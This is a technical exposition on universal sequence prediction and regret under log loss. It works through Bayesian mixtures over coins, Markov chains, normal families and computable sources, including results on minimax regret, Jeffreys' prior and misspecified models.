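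The forecaster who assumed a fair coin when the true chance of heads was 0.7 lost 82 nats over 1,000 tosses. If he had instead given the fair coin and the 0.7 coin a weight of 1/2 each, he would have lost at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over any number of tosses. His first forecast would have been 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7. After every toss, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's weight by the probability of the outcome under that coin, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A head on the first toss raises the weight of the 0.7 coin to 0.58 and the forecast to 0.617. After a few hundred tosses, almost all the weight is usually on the 0.7 coin.

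Even with a million equally weighted candidates the limit is only 13.8 nats, and doubling their number adds 0.69.

The bound holds even if the weights express incorrect beliefs about the source. Frey and colleagues stress this point and note that practitioners often just choose a uniform prior. Giving the true source a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 1/2 raises the bound by 6.2 nats in total, which is soon negligible per round. The bound fails only if the true source has a weight of zero.

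### A coin with any bias

In the family of all possible coins, a uniform prior gives no single coin a positive weight, so the regret needs a direct calculation. For a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads, the mixture is an integral over the chance of heads θ:

Q = ∫ from 0 to 1 of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The forecast for heads on the next toss is the probability of the sequence with a head added, divided by the probability of the sequence itself:

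[ (k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)! ] ÷ [ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ] = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head, and 0.6996 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, as Ryabko (2019) recounts in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it won't rise tomorrow. The calculation wrongly treats days as independent tosses of one coin.

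The added 1 and 2 matter most at the start. Merhav and Feder point out that a learner who forecasts the raw share of heads, k/n, gives tails zero probability after an initial run of heads, so the first tail makes the loss infinite.

The regret follows from a second reading of the formula for Q. It equals 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of ways to arrange k heads among n tosses. So Q gives every number of heads from 0 to n the same probability, and every order of the same tosses the same probability too. Any real coin also treats all orders alike, so only the number of heads contributes to the divergence:

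D(P‖Q) = ln(n + 1) − H(number of heads),

where H is the entropy of the number of heads under the true coin. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin this is 6.91 − 4.18 = 2.73 nats. A forecast fixed at 0.7 loses 87 nats on the same coin. After a million tosses, the totals are 6.2 and about 87,000.

Even in an unlucky run, the regret under log loss is at most ln(n + 1), because any coin assigns the observed number of heads a probability of at most 1 and Q assigns it 1/(n + 1).

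A very good fixed guess can still beat learning for a long time. Always assuming 0.69 for the 0.7 coin gives a lower expected total loss than Laplace's rule for about the first 18,000 tosses, and a higher one after that.

The regret grows logarithmically because the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. After t tosses, the squared error in the estimated chance of heads averages about θ(1 − θ)/t. Dividing by 2θ(1 − θ), as for any small error in a coin's bias, gives an expected regret of about 1/(2t) on the next toss. Summing over n tosses gives ½ ln n plus a constant. The ln(1/w) bound also gives ½ ln n. In n tosses, a learner can tell two coins apart only if their biases differ by at least about 1/√n, so the family behaves like √n distinct coins, each with a weight of about 1/√n, and the bound is about ln √n = ½ ln n.

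### Smooth families

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron found the corresponding formula for families with d adjustable parameters, which Merhav and Feder present in their survey. If the members vary smoothly with the parameters θ, and the true θ is not at the edge of the permitted range, then

D(P_θ‖Q) = (d/2) ln( n/(2πe) ) + ½ ln det I(θ) + ln( 1/w(θ) ) + a remainder that goes to zero.

Here w(θ) is the prior density at the true parameters, and I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution of a single outcome changes when the parameters change slightly. For a fair coin with a uniform prior, d = 1, I = 4 and w = 1, and the formula again gives 2.73 nats.

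The leading term is (d/2) ln n, or (1/2) ln n for each parameter, and it doesn't depend on the prior. Halving the prior density at the true parameters adds 0.69 nats in total. Merhav and Feder conclude that in such families one can choose a prior that gives the mixture a simple formula, like Laplace's.

The condition about the edge excludes cases such as a two-headed coin, for which the regret grows twice as fast as in the formula. The coin always lands heads, so the entropy in the exact expression is zero and the regret after n tosses is ln(n + 1), or 6.91 nats for 1,000 tosses.

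Atteson (1999), in *The asymptotic redundancy of Bayes rules for Markov chains*, extended the analysis to Markov chains of fixed order, where the order is the length of the chain's memory. A binary chain of order m has 2^m free probabilities, one for each possible sequence of the last m outcomes, so the leading term is 2^(m−1) ln n. With an independent uniform prior on each probability, the mixture applies Laplace's rule separately to each sequence. After three wet days, for example, it counts how often rain has followed three wet days in the past. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, proved a comparable result for sources whose observations are dependent and whose behaviour may change over time.

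For a chain of order 10, the leading term at 1,000 rounds is 512 × 6.9, or about 3,500 nats. Yet a forecaster who says 1/2 every time never loses more than 693 nats in 1,000 rounds. The formula applies only once each of the 1,024 possible recent pasts has come up many times, and 1,000 rounds are too few for all of them to come up even once.

Memory also changes how the regret is spread over time. For the coin, the regret on the last toss is about 1/(2n), much less than the average per toss, which is around (ln n)/(2n). Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, studied a single forecast made after n observations of a chain with k states. For three or more states, the worst-case divergence is of order (k²/n) ln(n/k²), which includes a logarithmic factor that the coin's last-toss regret lacks. The chain may enter a state it has rarely visited,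 and then even a long record gives little information about what comes next.

### The best prior for the worst case

So far the prior has been arbitrary. A cautious learner might want the Q with the smallest worst-case regret over the family. This smallest value is called the minimax regret, and it has an exact expression in information theory.

Let Q_w be the mixture with prior w, and let Q be any predictor at all. Splitting the logarithm gives

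Σ_θ w_θ D(P_θ‖Q) = Σ_θ w_θ D(P_θ‖Q_w) + D(Q_w‖Q).

The last term is never negative, so no predictor has lower average regret over the prior than the mixture. The mixture's average regret, the first term on the right, is the mutual information between the member and the data, which measures how much we learn from the sequence about which member produced it. Any predictor's worst-case regret is at least its average regret, so it is at least this mutual information for every prior. The largest mutual information over all priors is the capacity C of a communication channel whose input is the choice of member and whose output is the sequence.

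The mixture whose prior maximizes the information attains this bound. If any member had a regret above C, shifting a little weight towards it would increase the information, which is already at its maximum. The mixture's worst-case regret is therefore exactly C, a result known as the redundancy-capacity theorem. Merhav and Feder credit Davisson with defining the worst-case and average versions of the problem, and Gallager with first noticing that they have the same solution.

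The theorem implies that a family is hard to predict when its members are easy to tell apart. Suppose the family has two coins, one fair and one with a 0.7 chance of heads. For a single toss, the best forecast is a 0.60 chance of heads, which has a regret of 0.021 nats on either coin. After 1,000 tosses, we can almost certainly tell which coin it is, and the capacity is close to its maximum of ln 2. Capacity depends on the number of distinguishable members, not on how far apart they are. Merhav and Feder illustrate this with one source that produces only 0s and another that produces only 1s. The divergence between them is infinite, but their equal mixture is 0.69 nats from each.

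A worst-case criterion is reasonable here because high regret is not confined to a few rare members of the family. Merhav and Feder describe their result that no predictor can have a regret much below C except on members with a small total weight under the capacity-achieving prior. The forecaster who guessed 0.69 did well on the 0.7 coin, but the range of coins on which such a guess does well shrinks as the number of tosses grows. Rissanen had earlier proved a similar result for smooth families, with (d/2) ln n as the limit.

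The optimal prior is awkward to use. With finitely many possible outcomes it puts all its weight on a finite set of members, it changes with n, and it is hard to compute. Jeffreys' prior, with density proportional to the square root of det I(θ), is a good substitute. In Clarke and Barron's formula this choice cancels the dependence on θ, so the regret is about the same for all members away from the edge. For the coin, the density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which favours strongly biased coins, and Laplace's rule becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1). The expected regret in nats over 1,000 tosses is then:

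| Predictor | Fair coin | 0.7 coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, uniform prior | 2.73 | 2.82 | 6.91 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 3.18 | 3.18 | 4.03 |
| Forecast fixed at 0.7 | 87.2 | 0 | 357 |

Jeffreys' prior has less than half a nat more regret in the middle of the range and almost three nats less at the edge. It is not quite optimal for the worst case, since its regret on the two-headed coin stays about 0.85 nats higher than on other coins however large n becomes. Merhav and Feder note that modifying the prior slightly removes this excess.

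### Infinitely many parameters

The sizes of a family's parameters matter as well as their number, so a family with infinitely many parameters is not necessarily hopeless. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, shows this for yes/no outcomes that respond to a stream of random inputs, each +1 or −1. The log-odds of the next outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. The learner doesn't know the coefficient of the input j steps back, but knows that its size is at most r_j and that the limits r_j have a finite sum B.

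Aggarwal proves that the minimax regret over n rounds is at most ½Γ and at least a constant times Γ, where

Γ = Σ from j = 1 to n of ln( 1 + (n − j + 1) r_j² ).

The factor n − j + 1 is the number of rounds that involve the coefficient. If the data can determine the coefficient much more precisely than the limit r_j does, learning it adds about ½ ln(n r_j²) to the regret, as for an ordinary parameter. If r_j is tiny, the term is roughly n r_j², and learning the coefficient adds about as much regret as ignoring it. The sum can therefore stay small even though the memory is unlimited.

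With k coefficients that can differ from zero, the regret is (k/2) ln n plus a bounded amount, which matches Clarke and Barron's result. If the limits shrink exponentially, r_j = Ae^(−αj), the regret grows like ln²(A²n)/(8α). For A = 1 and α = 1/2, ½Γ is about 11 nats at 1,000 rounds and 45 at a million. If the limits shrink only as a power of j, r_j = Aj^(−s) with s > 1, the regret is of order n^(1/(2s)). This grows much faster than a logarithm, but the regret per round still goes to zero. With s = 2, the total regret doubles when the number of rounds increases 16-fold.

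The constant in the lower bound is only about 0.0074 when B is at most 1, and smaller when B is larger. In the power-law case, the theorem therefore gives the regret's growth rate but determines its size only to within a large factor. In the exponential case, ½Γ is asymptotically exact.

A mixture again achieves the upper bound. Its prior makes the coefficients independent and normally distributed with standard deviations r_j. The bound holds even though this prior gives weight to coefficients larger than r_j, which the problem rules out.

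### Unknown order and unlimited memory

Suppose the learner knows that the source is a Markov chain but not its order. It can build a mixture Q_k for each order k and then mix these mixtures with weights of its own, for example 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Comparing Q with one of its ingredients, as in the two-line proof, shows that for any source P

D(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖Q_k) + ln(1/w_k).

For a chain of order 3, the weight is 1/20, so not knowing the order adds at most 3.0 nats to the regret. The learner does nearly as well as if it had known the right subfamily in advance, a property Merhav and Feder call hierarchical universality.

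The same mixture can also predict sources that are not Markov chains of any order. A source is stationary if the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it occurs, and the next outcome may depend on outcomes arbitrarily far in the past. Boris Ryabko proved that for every stationary source with finitely many possible outcomes, the expected regret per round of a mixture over all orders goes to zero. Daniil Ryabko's book gives a proof. For binary outcomes, a version of the argument goes as follows.

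Let h_k be the entropy of the next outcome for someone who knows the source but sees only the last k outcomes. As k increases, h_k falls towards a limit h. Ignoring everything more than k steps back therefore adds at most h_k − h per round. The learner also has to find the best chain of order k. If it applies Laplace's rule to each of the 2^k recent pasts, this adds at most 2^k ln(n + 1) in total, because the regret for each past is at most ln(n + 1). The first k rounds, which lack a full past, add at most k ln 2. Together,

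D(P‖Q)/n ≤ (h_k − h) + [ 2^k ln(n + 1) + k ln 2 + ln(1/w_k) ] / n.

A large enough k makes the first term as small as we like, and for any fixed k, the second term goes to zero as n grows. The learner does not need to choose k, because the inequality holds for every k.

How long this takes depends on the source, and no limit covers them all. For example, a stationary source can repeat a pattern of 1,000 binary digits forever, starting at a random point. Someone who knows the pattern is uncertain only about the starting point, so their expected total log loss is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For a learner who doesn't know the pattern, the first 1,000 digits could be anything. Averaged over all possible patterns, any predictor loses at least 693 nats in those rounds, so for some pattern its regret is at least 686 nats. Assigning probability 1/2 to every digit would have done about as well.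 The same construction works for every n, with a pattern of n digits.

Merhav and Feder call this kind of guarantee weak universality. The regret per round goes to zero for each source, but no single rate holds for all sources. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the basis of many file-compression programs, is also weakly universal for stationary sources.

### All computable sources

The largest family in common theoretical use contains every distribution that a computer program can calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of this kind in 1964, as a weighted average over programs in which longer programs have lower weights, and Leonid Levin later defined a closely related mixture over distributions. Hutter gives each distribution the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The ln(1/w) bound then becomes

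D(P‖Q) ≤ K ln 2.

A source with a short description is therefore easy to learn, and nothing in the bound requires independence, stationarity or a finite memory.

Hutter argues that assuming the family contains the source is "not a serious constraint" if the family is large enough. In support, he says that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Ryabko is more cautious and calls the computability of all the probabilities in the world a philosophical premise. For simple families, the assumption can matter less than it seems to. For example, a mixture over coins with rational biases also predicts a coin with an irrational bias, with a regret per round that goes to zero, because there is always a rational bias close to the true one.

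The assumption is mild if we accept the premise, but the guarantee is much weaker than for a small family. Suppose the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text. The regret is then at most 693 nats. For decisions with losses between 0 and 1, the square-root bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 only after about 139,000 rounds. For a program of 10 kilobytes, the limit is 55,000 nats, and the same guarantee takes 11 million rounds. The program length also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can lengthen the program by as much as the length of a translator between the two languages.

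The choice of weights, which hardly mattered for the coin, is important in an infinite family. Ryabko considers sources that produce k zeros and then only ones. For the source that switches after 1,000 zeros, the regret is 14 nats with weights proportional to 1/k² and 693 nats with weights 2^(−k). Hutter's weights avoid the large regret here because a short program can specify the number 1,000, but they favour numbers with short descriptions over others of the same size.

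In another of Ryabko's examples, the family contains every binary sequence that is all zeros from some point on. There are countably many of these, so a mixture can give each one a positive weight and have finite total regret on it. The mixture eventually predicts each sequence well, but at every stage there are others it still predicts badly. For any choice of weights, there are infinitely many times n at which the mixture's total loss on some member is larger than that of a forecaster who always predicts 1/2, and the gap eventually exceeds any fixed number.

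This doesn't mean a different kind of predictor would do better. Ryabko (2018) proved in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* that for any family and any predictor, there is a mixture over the family whose regret after n rounds exceeds the predictor's by at most about 8 ln n, for every member of the family and every n. At 1,000 rounds the leading term is 55 nats, which is a lot for a coin but little for a source with a 10-kilobyte program. The theorem shows that good weights exist but doesn't give a general method for finding them, which Ryabko calls perhaps the most important step still missing.

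Computation is a harder obstacle than any of these constants. No program can achieve a vanishing regret per round on every computable source. If one did, a second program could run it on the outcomes so far and produce whichever of two outcomes it had given the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so it belongs to the family, but the first program loses at least ln 2 on every outcome, while a forecaster who knows the sequence loses nothing. Hutter's mixture is an exception only because no program can compute it. Programs can approximate some versions of it ever more closely, but they cannot determine how close the approximation is. Frey and colleagues call the family a powerful theoretical illustration that is not directly applicable to practical problems.

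Hutter's claim therefore holds for the statistical side of the problem, where the extra loss can be smaller than the constants suggest. A learner that expects a coin but isn't sure can give a weight of 0.99 to the mixture over coins and 0.01 to a much larger mixture. If the source is a coin, including the larger mixture adds at most 0.01 nats to the 2.7 for 1,000 tosses. If the source belongs only to the larger family, the learner loses at most 4.6 nats more than it would have with the larger mixture alone. Enlarging a family need not do much harm to predictions for the simple sources in it, provided they keep most of the weight.

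On a real computer, however, the larger mixture has to leave out programs that are too long or too slow. Many of the distributions it omits are computable, and some may describe the data well. The assumption that the family contains the source is then no longer mild, because the family includes only programs that the learner can run in practice.

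## Predicting a source that lies outside the family

Suppose a learner mixes only over coins with chances of heads from 0.25 to 0.75, but the actual coin lands heads 90% of the time. As the tosses come in, Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to coins at or just below 0.75, and the forecasts settle there. The 0.75 coin is the KL projection of the source onto the family, which is the member with the smallest divergence from the source. That divergence is 0.072 nats, and the learner keeps losing about that much per toss on average.

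### Two parts of the loss

For independent draws, let p be the distribution of a single outcome and p* its KL projection. Let P and P* be the distributions that p and p* give for the whole sequence. Splitting ln(P/Q) into ln(P/P*) + ln(P*/Q) and averaging over the source's sequences gives

D(P‖Q) = n·D(p‖p*) + E_P[ ln( P*(z₁, …, zₙ) / Q(z₁, …, zₙ) ) ].

The last term is the regret against the best member of the family, and "regret" has this meaning from here on. The term n·D(p‖p*) is the excess loss of the best member, which more data cannot remove.

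The regret can still be tiny, because the ln(1/w) bound holds with w as the prior weight of p*. The proof of the bound does not require the source to belong to the family. With a weight of 0.1 on the 0.75 coin, the regret is at most 2.3 nats over any number of tosses, but the total loss relative to someone who knows the coin's true bias is about 72 nats after 1,000 tosses and 72,000 after a million. A mixture over all coins would lose only about 3.2 nats in the first 1,000 tosses by the same measure.

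The built-in loss does not always affect decisions. Under 0-1 loss it has no effect here, because probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 both lead to the guess "heads".

A source with memory can cause larger losses. Vituri and Feder consider predicting a two-state Markov chain with a family of coins. Suppose each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, and wet and dry days are equally common in the long run. The best coin is then the fair one, which loses 0.693 nats a day, compared with 0.325 for a forecaster who knows the chain. Over 1,000 days, a mixture over all coins with Jeffreys' prior has a regret of about −0.8 nats, so it does slightly better than the best coin, but it still loses about 367 nats more than the forecaster who knows the chain. Under 0-1 loss, the mixture's guesses are wrong on about half the days, compared with one day in ten for that forecaster.

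The regret is negative because long wet and dry spells push the share of wet days further from one half than fair coin flips would, and the mixture predicts better than the fair coin by adapting to that share. If the weather alternated almost perfectly, the share would stay at one half, where the fair coin fits as well as any other coin. Vituri and Feder find that the mixture's regret is then half a nat higher than when the data really come from a coin.

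Small regret does make the built-in loss easier to detect. Feder and Polyanskiy suggest comparing two families by running a good predictor for each on the same data and choosing the one with the lower log loss. Since both regrets are small, most of the difference in loss comes from the families. In the weather example, the log loss of a mixture over first-order chains would be about 360 nats lower than that of the mixture over coins.

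### Three worst cases

How much does the regret increase when the source may lie outside the family? Feder and Polyanskiy compare three minimax regrets. In each, the learner picks Q to make the largest possible regret as small as it can:

- Cₙ, when the source belongs to the family. This is the capacity from the previous section.
- Fₙ, when the source may be any distribution whose draws are independent and identically distributed.
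- Γₙ, when the data may be any sequence at all, and the competitor is the member that fits that sequence best.

Each setting allows everything that the one before it allows, so Cₙ ≤ Fₙ ≤ Γₙ.

Normalised maximum likelihood, a predictor found by Yuri Shtarkov, attains Γₙ. It gives each sequence the highest probability that any member of the family gives it, divided by the sum of these highest probabilities over all sequences. For two tosses and the family of all coins, the highest probabilities are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. They sum to 2.5, so the predictor gives the sequences probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The regret is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, on all four. No predictor has a smaller worst-case regret, because raising the probability of one sequence means lowering that of another. If the data do come from a coin, a different predictor guarantees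 an expected regret of at most ln(17/8), or 0.75 nats.

Coins cannot separate Cₙ from Fₙ, because every independent and identically distributed source of heads and tails is a coin. Feder and Polyanskiy therefore use points in d-dimensional space. Their family consists of normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction and an unknown mean in a closed, bounded region of positive volume. They prove that

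Fₙ = Cₙ + o(1) and Γₙ = Cₙ + d/2 + o(1),

where o(1) stands for a remainder that goes to zero. For a one-dimensional mean between −5 and 5 and 1,000 draws, Cₙ is about 4.3 nats and Γₙ about 4.8. Allowing every other distribution as the source, however unlike a normal one, adds almost nothing to the regret.

The extra d/2 arises because the competitor for an arbitrary sequence chooses its mean after seeing the data. It uses the average of the observed data, whereas the competitor for a random source has to use one mean for all runs. With variance 1, the squared distance between the observed average and the true mean averages 1/n per dimension. Fitting the mean to the data lowers the total log loss by n/2 times this, or half a nat per dimension. Feder and Polyanskiy show that a competitor with this hindsight raises the regret to Γₙ even when the source belongs to the family.

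### The predictor that achieves this

Neither standard predictor attains Fₙ. In one dimension, if the source has variance V, a mean inside the permitted range and no heavy tails, Shtarkov's predictor has an expected regret of about Γₙ − V/2. This equals Cₙ when V is 1 and rises towards Γₙ as V approaches 0. Building the predictor from normal distributions with variance 1 − 1/n instead of 1 makes the regret Cₙ for every V, which lowers it when V is below 1 and raises it when V is above 1.

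Sources with heavy tails require a further correction. Suppose the permitted means lie between −b and b. Feder and Polyanskiy's example of a problematic source almost always produces 0, but with probability 1/(4b²n²) it produces 2bn or −2bn, with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With b = 5 and n = 1,000 values per run, the rare values are ±10,000, and about one run in 100,000 contains one.

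Nearly every run is all zeros, and on those Shtarkov's original predictor has a regret of Γₙ. In the rare other runs, the observed average jumps to 2b or −2b, outside the permitted range. A predictor that followed the average all the way to ±2b would beat the competitor, whose mean is 0, by about 2b²n nats. Averaged over all runs, this gain is half a nat, enough to lower the regret to Cₙ. Shtarkov's predictor follows the average only as far as ±b, which gains 3/8 of a nat, so its regret exceeds Cₙ by 1/8 of a nat however large n becomes. The mixture with Jeffreys' prior has the same problem. Narrowing the variance doesn't help, because this source already has variance 1.

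The repaired predictor puts most of its weight on the narrowed version of Shtarkov's predictor, with a slightly widened range of means. It gives the remaining small weight λ to a second component that allows the average to lie anywhere, with exponentially decreasing probability. In ordinary runs, the second component adds about λ nats to the regret. In the rare runs where the average falls outside the widened range, the second component still assigns it some probability. Feder and Polyanskiy leave open whether any Bayesian mixture could do as well.

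An eighth of a nat hardly matters in practice. The choice between using a mixture and forecasting with the member that best fits the past matters much more. Feder and Polyanskiy cite Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij, who showed that the regret of the best-fit method grows like (V/2) ln n in this family. For a source with variance 4, that is about 15 nats over 1,000 rounds, compared with about 3 for the mixture.

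The reason is easy to check. After t outcomes the squared error of the observed average is V/t on average, so a forecast with variance 1 centred there loses V/(2t) more than the best member. A mixture with a flat prior uses the variance 1 + 1/t, to allow for its uncertainty about the mean. Its expected excess loss is

½ ln(1 + 1/t) + V(1 + 1/t) / ( 2(1 + 1/t) ) − V/2 = ½ ln(1 + 1/t),

whatever V is. Both methods still incur the loss built into the family, which for variance 4 is 0.81 nats a round.

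### Capacity with a penalty

Vituri and Feder describe the regret under misspecification in a form that explains why outside sources add so little. Take a prior over all the sources that might generate the data, not only over the family. Then the minimax regret is

max over priors of { I(source; data) − average of D(source‖family) }.

Here I is the mutual information between the source and the sequence, and D(source‖family) is the divergence from the source to its KL projection, both over all n rounds. Without the second term, the expression would be the capacity of the larger set of sources. The proof follows that of the redundancy-capacity theorem, and the best Q is the mixture of the sources weighted by the maximising prior.

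We can think of the prior as the choice of an opponent who wants the regret to be large. Giving weight to distant sources makes the data more informative, but the family's best member also predicts those sources badly, which reduces the regret. Information typically grows like ln n, while the penalty for a fixed source outside the family grows like n. If the family contains the coins with a probability of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, and the source may be any coin, 1,000 tosses carry at most about 3.2 nats of information. The penalty for the 0.9 coin is 72 nats. The opponent can therefore give at most about 4% of the weight to coins at least that far from the family.

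The same reasoning leads to a general theorem of Feder and Polyanskiy. Let Θ_ε be the family enlarged by every possible source within a divergence of ε per draw. If the capacity of the whole set of sources grows more slowly than n, then

Cₙ(Θ) ≤ minimax regret ≤ Cₙ(Θ_ε) + o(1),

and ε may itself shrink to zero, provided it shrinks more slowly than that capacity divided by n. A learner can therefore enlarge the family slightly and use an ordinary predictor for sources inside it. This works well when a slight enlargement barely changes the capacity.

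Feder and Polyanskiy give an example in which enlarging the family greatly increases the capacity. Each observation is an infinite list of numbers, and number j is an unknown mean between 0 and 2^(−j) plus normal noise with variance 1, for j = 0, 1, 2, and so on. In the original family, every mean after the first is zero, so the capacity grows like ½ ln n. But for any fixed ε, all the means from some point on can vary freely in the enlarged family, because they are so small. With n observations, a learner can detect means larger than about 1/√n. About ½ log₂ n of the means can be that large, and each contributes up to about ½ ln n, so the capacity of the enlarged family grows like ln² n.

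The example shows that the upper bound on the regret can grow like ln² n, but it does not support Vituri and Feder's conclusion that the regret itself can. A learner can treat every number after the first as pure noise. Every member of the family does the same, so these numbers add nothing to the regret, which still grows like ½ ln n. Ignoring the small means increases the loss, but that increase belongs to the part of the loss built into the family.

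In another of Feder and Polyanskiy's examples, outside sources do change the regret drastically. The family contains every distribution on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with a mean of at most 1. The minimax regret is finite for sources in the family, growing roughly like √n, but infinite for arbitrary independent and identically distributed sources, even over a single round. If the source always produces the positive number m, the best member gives m a probability of 1/m, so a learner who wants to keep the regret below R must give m a probability of at least e^(−R)/m. No learner can do this for every m, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum and the probabilities can't total more than 1.

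### A single forecast after a batch of data

In the batch setting, the learner studies a fixed set of outcomes and then makes one forecast. Vituri and Feder show that the minimax regret again equals information minus a penalty, where the information is now how much the next outcome would tell the learner about the source, given the outcomes already seen. They computed this regret for coins with an algorithm that adjusts the prior step by step until an upper and a lower bound on the regret meet. The table gives the regret of the nth forecast multiplied by 2n, so that one free parameter contributes about 1.

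| Possible sources (chance of heads) | Family | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.871 | 0.980 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.873 | 0.982 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.991 | 1.003 |

Letting the source be any coin raises the regret by about 0.2%. Letting the competitor be any coin as well raises it by a further 14% at n = 100 and 2% at n = 1,000. The prior that maximises the regret in the middle row drops quickly outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

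The forecasts also depend mainly on the family. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. For n = 100 and a family of coins with heads probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, the best predictor adds about 1.3 of each over most of the range, whether or not the source may lie outside the family. When the family includes every coin, the best predictor adds about one of each.

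Vituri and Feder also consider distributions over several symbols, where the family allows only some of the symbols that the source may produce. If a source can produce a forbidden symbol, its divergence to the family is infinite, so the opponent gives it no weight. The minimax regret is therefore about d′/(2n), where d′ is the number of free parameters in the family, the same as if the forbidden symbols did not exist. But when a forbidden symbol appears, every member of the family incurs infinite log loss, so the regret guarantee gives no useful bound on the learner's own loss.

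For the d-dimensional normal family with an unrestricted mean, the minimax regret of one forecast after n outcomes is exactly (d/2) ln(1 + 1/n) for any independent and identically distributed source with finite variance. Vituri and Feder credit this result to Jaouad Mourtada. In one dimension, this equals the regret calculated above for the flat-prior mixture.

Arbitrary sequences are harder in the batch setting, because a single final outcome could be anything. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, leave out each of the N outcomes in turn, forecast it from the others and average the regret. For m possible symbols, the minimax regret is about (m − 1)/N, twice the (m − 1)/(2N) for a source in the family. The difference arises because the competitor is chosen in hindsight, which gives it an advantage of half a nat per parameter. In sequential prediction, this advantage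 adds only a constant to a regret that grows like ln N. In the leave-one-out setting, the advantage averaged over N forecasts is as large as the regret from having to learn the parameter.

### Mixing only over the family

The best predictors so far may use distributions outside the family. Bayesian learners usually mix only over its members, and Vituri and Feder calculate how much this restriction adds to the regret. In sequential prediction, the restriction adds at most about half a nat per parameter for families such as coins, normal distributions and Markov chains of fixed order, when the KL projection is not at the edge of the family. Jeffreys' prior attains this. In the batch setting, the restriction does not change the leading term of the regret, which is 1/(2n) per parameter.

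The source with the lowest variance determines how far the regret rises above Cₙ. Suppose the family consists of normal distributions with variance 1, and the source may also produce Poisson counts with a mean as low as 0.2. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the lowest variance is 0.2, and the regret on that source is (1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.4 nats, above Cₙ.

The choice of prior matters more at the edge of the family. After 1,000 tosses of the 0.9 coin, a uniform prior from 0.25 to 0.75 has a regret of about 6 nats, compared with a Cₙ of about 2.1, and this regret grows like ln n instead of ½ ln n. Giving the 0.25 and 0.75 coins a weight of 0.1 each limits the regret to 2.3 nats and adds only about 0.2 nats for coins well inside the range. Vituri and Feder's numerical optimum has almost the same penalty, 0.3 bits or 0.2 nats, when the source may be any coin.

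### Families that mixtures cannot combine

These results depend on the structure of the family. For a countable family, a mixture has bounded regret against each member, whatever the source. Ryabko constructs an uncountable family for which every mixture over the members fails, even though a good predictor exists.

A coin produces 1 with probability 0.11 and 0 otherwise. For every infinite sequence in which the share of 1s is about 0.11, the family contains one predictor. It uses the coin's probabilities as long as the data match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it assigns probability 1 to a third symbol, 2, in every later round. Each predictor loses about 0.35 nats per round on its own sequence. A predictor that always uses the coin's probabilities has the same loss on all of these sequences, but it is not in the family.

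A mixture has to divide its weight among the sequences. The number of typical sequences of length n grows like e^(0.35n), so on most sequences the members that still match the data after n rounds have a combined prior weight of about e^(−0.35n). This adds another 0.35 nats of loss per round. After 1,000 rounds, the coin's total loss is about 347 nats and the mixture's is about 693, no better than giving 0 and 1 equal probability every time. No choice of prior over the original family can fix this, but adding a simple predictor based on the coin and a few others does.

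Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a family large enough to contain the source, even if prediction within it is difficult. As the previous section showed, when the family contains the source, there is always a mixture whose regret is close to that of the best predictor. The counterexample is artificial, and the problem does not arise for Markov chains of all finite orders. Ryabko proved in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2011) that a single predictor can do as well per round, in the long run, as the best such chain on every source.

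The 2011 paper also introduced a compromise between assuming that the source belongs to the family and assuming nothing about it. The learner assumes only that some member of the family predicts the source well, meaning that the divergence per round between the source and that member goes to zero. For example, someone who models text with Markov chains need only assume that some chain predicts the text well, not that a chain generated it. If some predictor succeeds on every source that meets this assumption, then so does a mixture of countably many members of the family.

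Even this compromise is impossible for stationary processes. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary…*, prove that no single predictor works for every source that at least one stationary process predicts well. In their proof, they take any sequence of 0s and 1s, however irregular, and build a stationary process that predicts it well.

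Imagine a counter that moves through the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. From position j it advances with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to 1. At position j the process outputs x_j. The counter returns often enough to have a stationary distribution, in which it is at position 1 about 61% of the time. Starting there, it advances n − 1 times without returning with probability

(1/4) × (4/9) × … × ((n − 1)²/n²) = 1/n².

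The process therefore gives the first n terms of the sequence a probability of at least 0.61/n², so its log loss on them is at most 2 ln n + 0.5. For 1,000 outcomes, the bound is 14.3 nats.

Every binary sequence thus has a stationary process that predicts it with a loss per round that tends to zero. Assuming that some stationary model predicts the data well rules out no sequences, so it is much weaker than assuming that the data are stationary. But for any single predictor, the construction that the previous section used against computable predictors gives a sequence on which that predictor loses at least 693 nats in 1,000 rounds.

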